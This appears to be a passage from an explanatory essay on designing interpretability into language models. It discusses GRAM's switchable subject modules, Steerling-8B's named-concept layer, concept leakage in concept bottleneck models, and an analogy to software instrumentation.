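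The largest version so far is GRAM, introduced in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026). GRAM adds four small modules to each feed-forward layer, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp.

1. For a virology text, the main network and the virology module both run. The module always learns from the text, while in the main experiment the main network learns from it only half the time.
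2. For general text, the main network learns, and a randomly chosen module sometimes runs too. This teaches the main network to work with or without the modules.
3. When the model is in use, the operator switches off the modules for subjects a customer shouldn't have access to.

Roland and colleagues compare GRAM with separate models trained without the restricted subjects. They score each model by the share of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same prediction error, so a model that scores 0.6 does as well as the ordinary one did after 60% of its training. In a small trial on children's stories, GRAM scored 0.94 on general stories and 0.95 on the topics it was meant to keep, while the separate models scored 0.96 on both. On one topic that was switched off, GRAM scored 0.61 and the separate models scored 0.65.

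In models of up to 5 billion parameters trained on real text, GRAM performed similarly to the separate models, and the gap in performance between allowed and removed subjects widened with model size. GRAM used no more training computation than one ordinary model and added at most 10% to the active feed-forward parameters. When half the training texts had no subject label, GRAM did better than the separate models. It scored 0.60 on removed subjects, where lower is better, while the separate models scored 0.85 because they had learned virology from unlabelled texts.

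The modules' names also seem fairly accurate. When the researchers switched one off, the extra error fell mostly on a small set of words specific to its subject. But a score of 0.6 on a removed subject also shows how much of the task the main network can do alone, since much of virology is ordinary English and general biology. The four subjects made up only about 1% of the 800-million-parameter model's training text. The main network does nearly everything else, and its parts still have no assigned meanings. Roland and colleagues haven't tested whether the separation survives the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

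GRAM's modules are like services on the shop's website. An engineer can switch one off and know roughly what will stop working, but can't use the module's name to find a fault inside it.

### A layer of named concepts

The company Guide Labs has tried to name thousands of parts at once. It argues in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* that interpretability "has to be designed in". In February 2026 it released Steerling-8B, a language model with a layer of named concepts just before the output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) explains how the model works.

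1. A language model tagged 44 million short passages. The team grouped the tags into more than 33,000 concepts, ranging from broad subjects to tones of voice, and trained a smaller model to label the whole training set with them.
2. During training, Steerling predicts missing words and also learns to predict each passage's concept labels.
3. The concept layer splits the transformer's final vector into three parts: a sum of directions for named concepts, a sum of directions for a much larger set of unnamed ones, and a remainder.
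4. The output layer uses only the sum of these parts, so the score of each possible token y splits the same way:

score(y) = k · w(y) + u · w(y) + r · w(y)

Here k, u and r are the named, unnamed and remaining parts, and w(y) is the output layer's list of weights for token y. Each term is exact for the real model, unlike an edge in an attribution graph. If the concept "football" adds 2 to the score for "goal", deleting that term lowers the score by exactly 2.

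Because Steerling was trained on text with words masked out, an engineer can also mask a word in the prompt to test whether it affected the output. This avoids the unfamiliar values that make ablation unreliable.

The concept layer makes up 4% of the model's parameters and seems to reduce its performance only modestly. On benchmarks, Steerling scored within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models, whose developers had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Those models differ from Steerling in other ways too, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the concept layer. Madsen and colleagues made a better comparison, between families of models trained with and without the layer, and found a small penalty that didn't grow over a thousandfold range of computation. These are the company's own results, but they are far more promising than the figures for sparse weights.

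How much of the output passes through named concepts is harder to judge. The main measure, concept contribution, adds up the sizes of the named and unnamed terms and divides by the total for all three. Two invented models show the difficulty:

| Model | Named concepts | Unnamed concepts | Remainder | Concept contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 80% |
| B | 0.4 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 80% |

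An engineer would learn much more from model A, but both models get the same score. Someone has to label the unnamed concepts after training, as with the features of a sparse autoencoder. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes thousands of these concepts, including British spelling, the word "you" in six languages, and broken text encoding.

Madsen and colleagues also report that their interpretability measures improve as models grow. Two of the four measures are also training objectives, so some improvement was to be expected. A third measures whether a concept's direction promotes words that match the concept's name. It is better evidence because the team didn't train for it directly.

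The layer can explain only so much because it comes after the transformer's attention and feed-forward steps. If Steerling answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8, the layer might show that a concept about comparing numbers promoted the answer, but not which step of the comparison went wrong. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim that the whole model is understandable.

### What a concept's name can leave out

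A concept's value can also contain information beyond what its name describes, which researchers call leakage. They have studied it most in image classifiers that first predict named concepts and then use those concepts to choose a class. Suppose such a classifier has to tell sparrows from eagles using only the concept "has wings". Both birds have wings, so the true concept can't separate them. But if the concept's value is 0.95 for sparrows and 0.85 for eagles, the last layer can tell them apart. The classifier then seems to rely on whether the bird has wings, when it actually relies on how far the value falls below 1.

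*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the accuracy a model gains beyond the best that the true concepts would allow, and notes that correcting a concept by hand can make a leaking model worse. In the bird example, setting the value to exactly 1 would remove the only clue. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tested one common design by shuffling the concepts, which should reduce accuracy to chance if the model depends on their meanings. The design leaked strongly because its last layer could infer the class from such continuous values. A newer design showed no sign of leakage in the same tests.

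A low leakage score doesn't guarantee that a model uses its concepts either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, and the one with almost no leakage had so little because it predicted the class from the image instead of from its concepts. Forcing a classifier to use only its concepts prevents this but can substantially reduce its accuracy, according to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026).

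Steerling's designers recognize this problem and give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. To discourage it, they sometimes replace the model's predicted concept values with the labels during training, which removes any extra information in the predicted values. But they do this less often as training goes on, and the values can still lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Another training objective discourages overlap between named and unnamed concepts, but it doesn't stop a named concept from containing extra information.

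The team also asked people to rate the names, showing them only each concept's characteristic words. The machine-written names scored 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had proposed. These ratings show that the concept list makes sense to readers, but they cannot show that the value inside Steerling contains only what the name describes.

Steerling's method of suppressing a concept is another reason for some caution about whether a named concept holds all the information on its subject. The designers push the model's activations away from the concept at many layers and also lower the scores of related words. If all information about publishing passed through the "publishing" concept, setting its value to zero should be enough. The extra steps may be partly intended to produce smoother text, but they would also be necessary if the unnamed concepts contained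 some of the same information.

The concepts' terms add directly to the model's output scores. A forum post about the model, also titled *Steerling-8B*, therefore goes too far in its tentative objection that training the concepts to match labels could make the model look interpretable even though the concepts have no effect on its decisions. The objection is stronger when applied to the concepts' names, because a misnamed concept would still mislead readers even if its contribution were exact.

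### Adding instrumentation before the fault

Software engineers add instrumentation because they expect to debug the program later. Google's engineers built in tracing before they knew which searches would be slow, and it reduced throughput only slightly. The extra parameters in GRAM and Steerling also add little overhead, and they let an engineer see which subject was involved. Training with sparse weights needs at least 100 times as much computation, but it is the only one of the three methods that lets researchers follow individual steps of a trained network's computation.

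Instrumentation also doesn't change the program's logic. If a programmer deletes the line that records "cache miss", the service still returns the same replies. Steerling's concept layer is part of the calculation, so its contributions are exact. But this also means that training, which log messages don't undergo, can change what a concept's value contains so that it no longer matches its name, whenever that improves the predictions.

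An engineer who finds that the logs lack a useful field can usually add it with a few lines of code and a new release. To add a named concept to Steerling in the same way as the original 33,000, Guide Labs would have to label training text for it, train the model further, and check that the old names still describe their concepts accurately.
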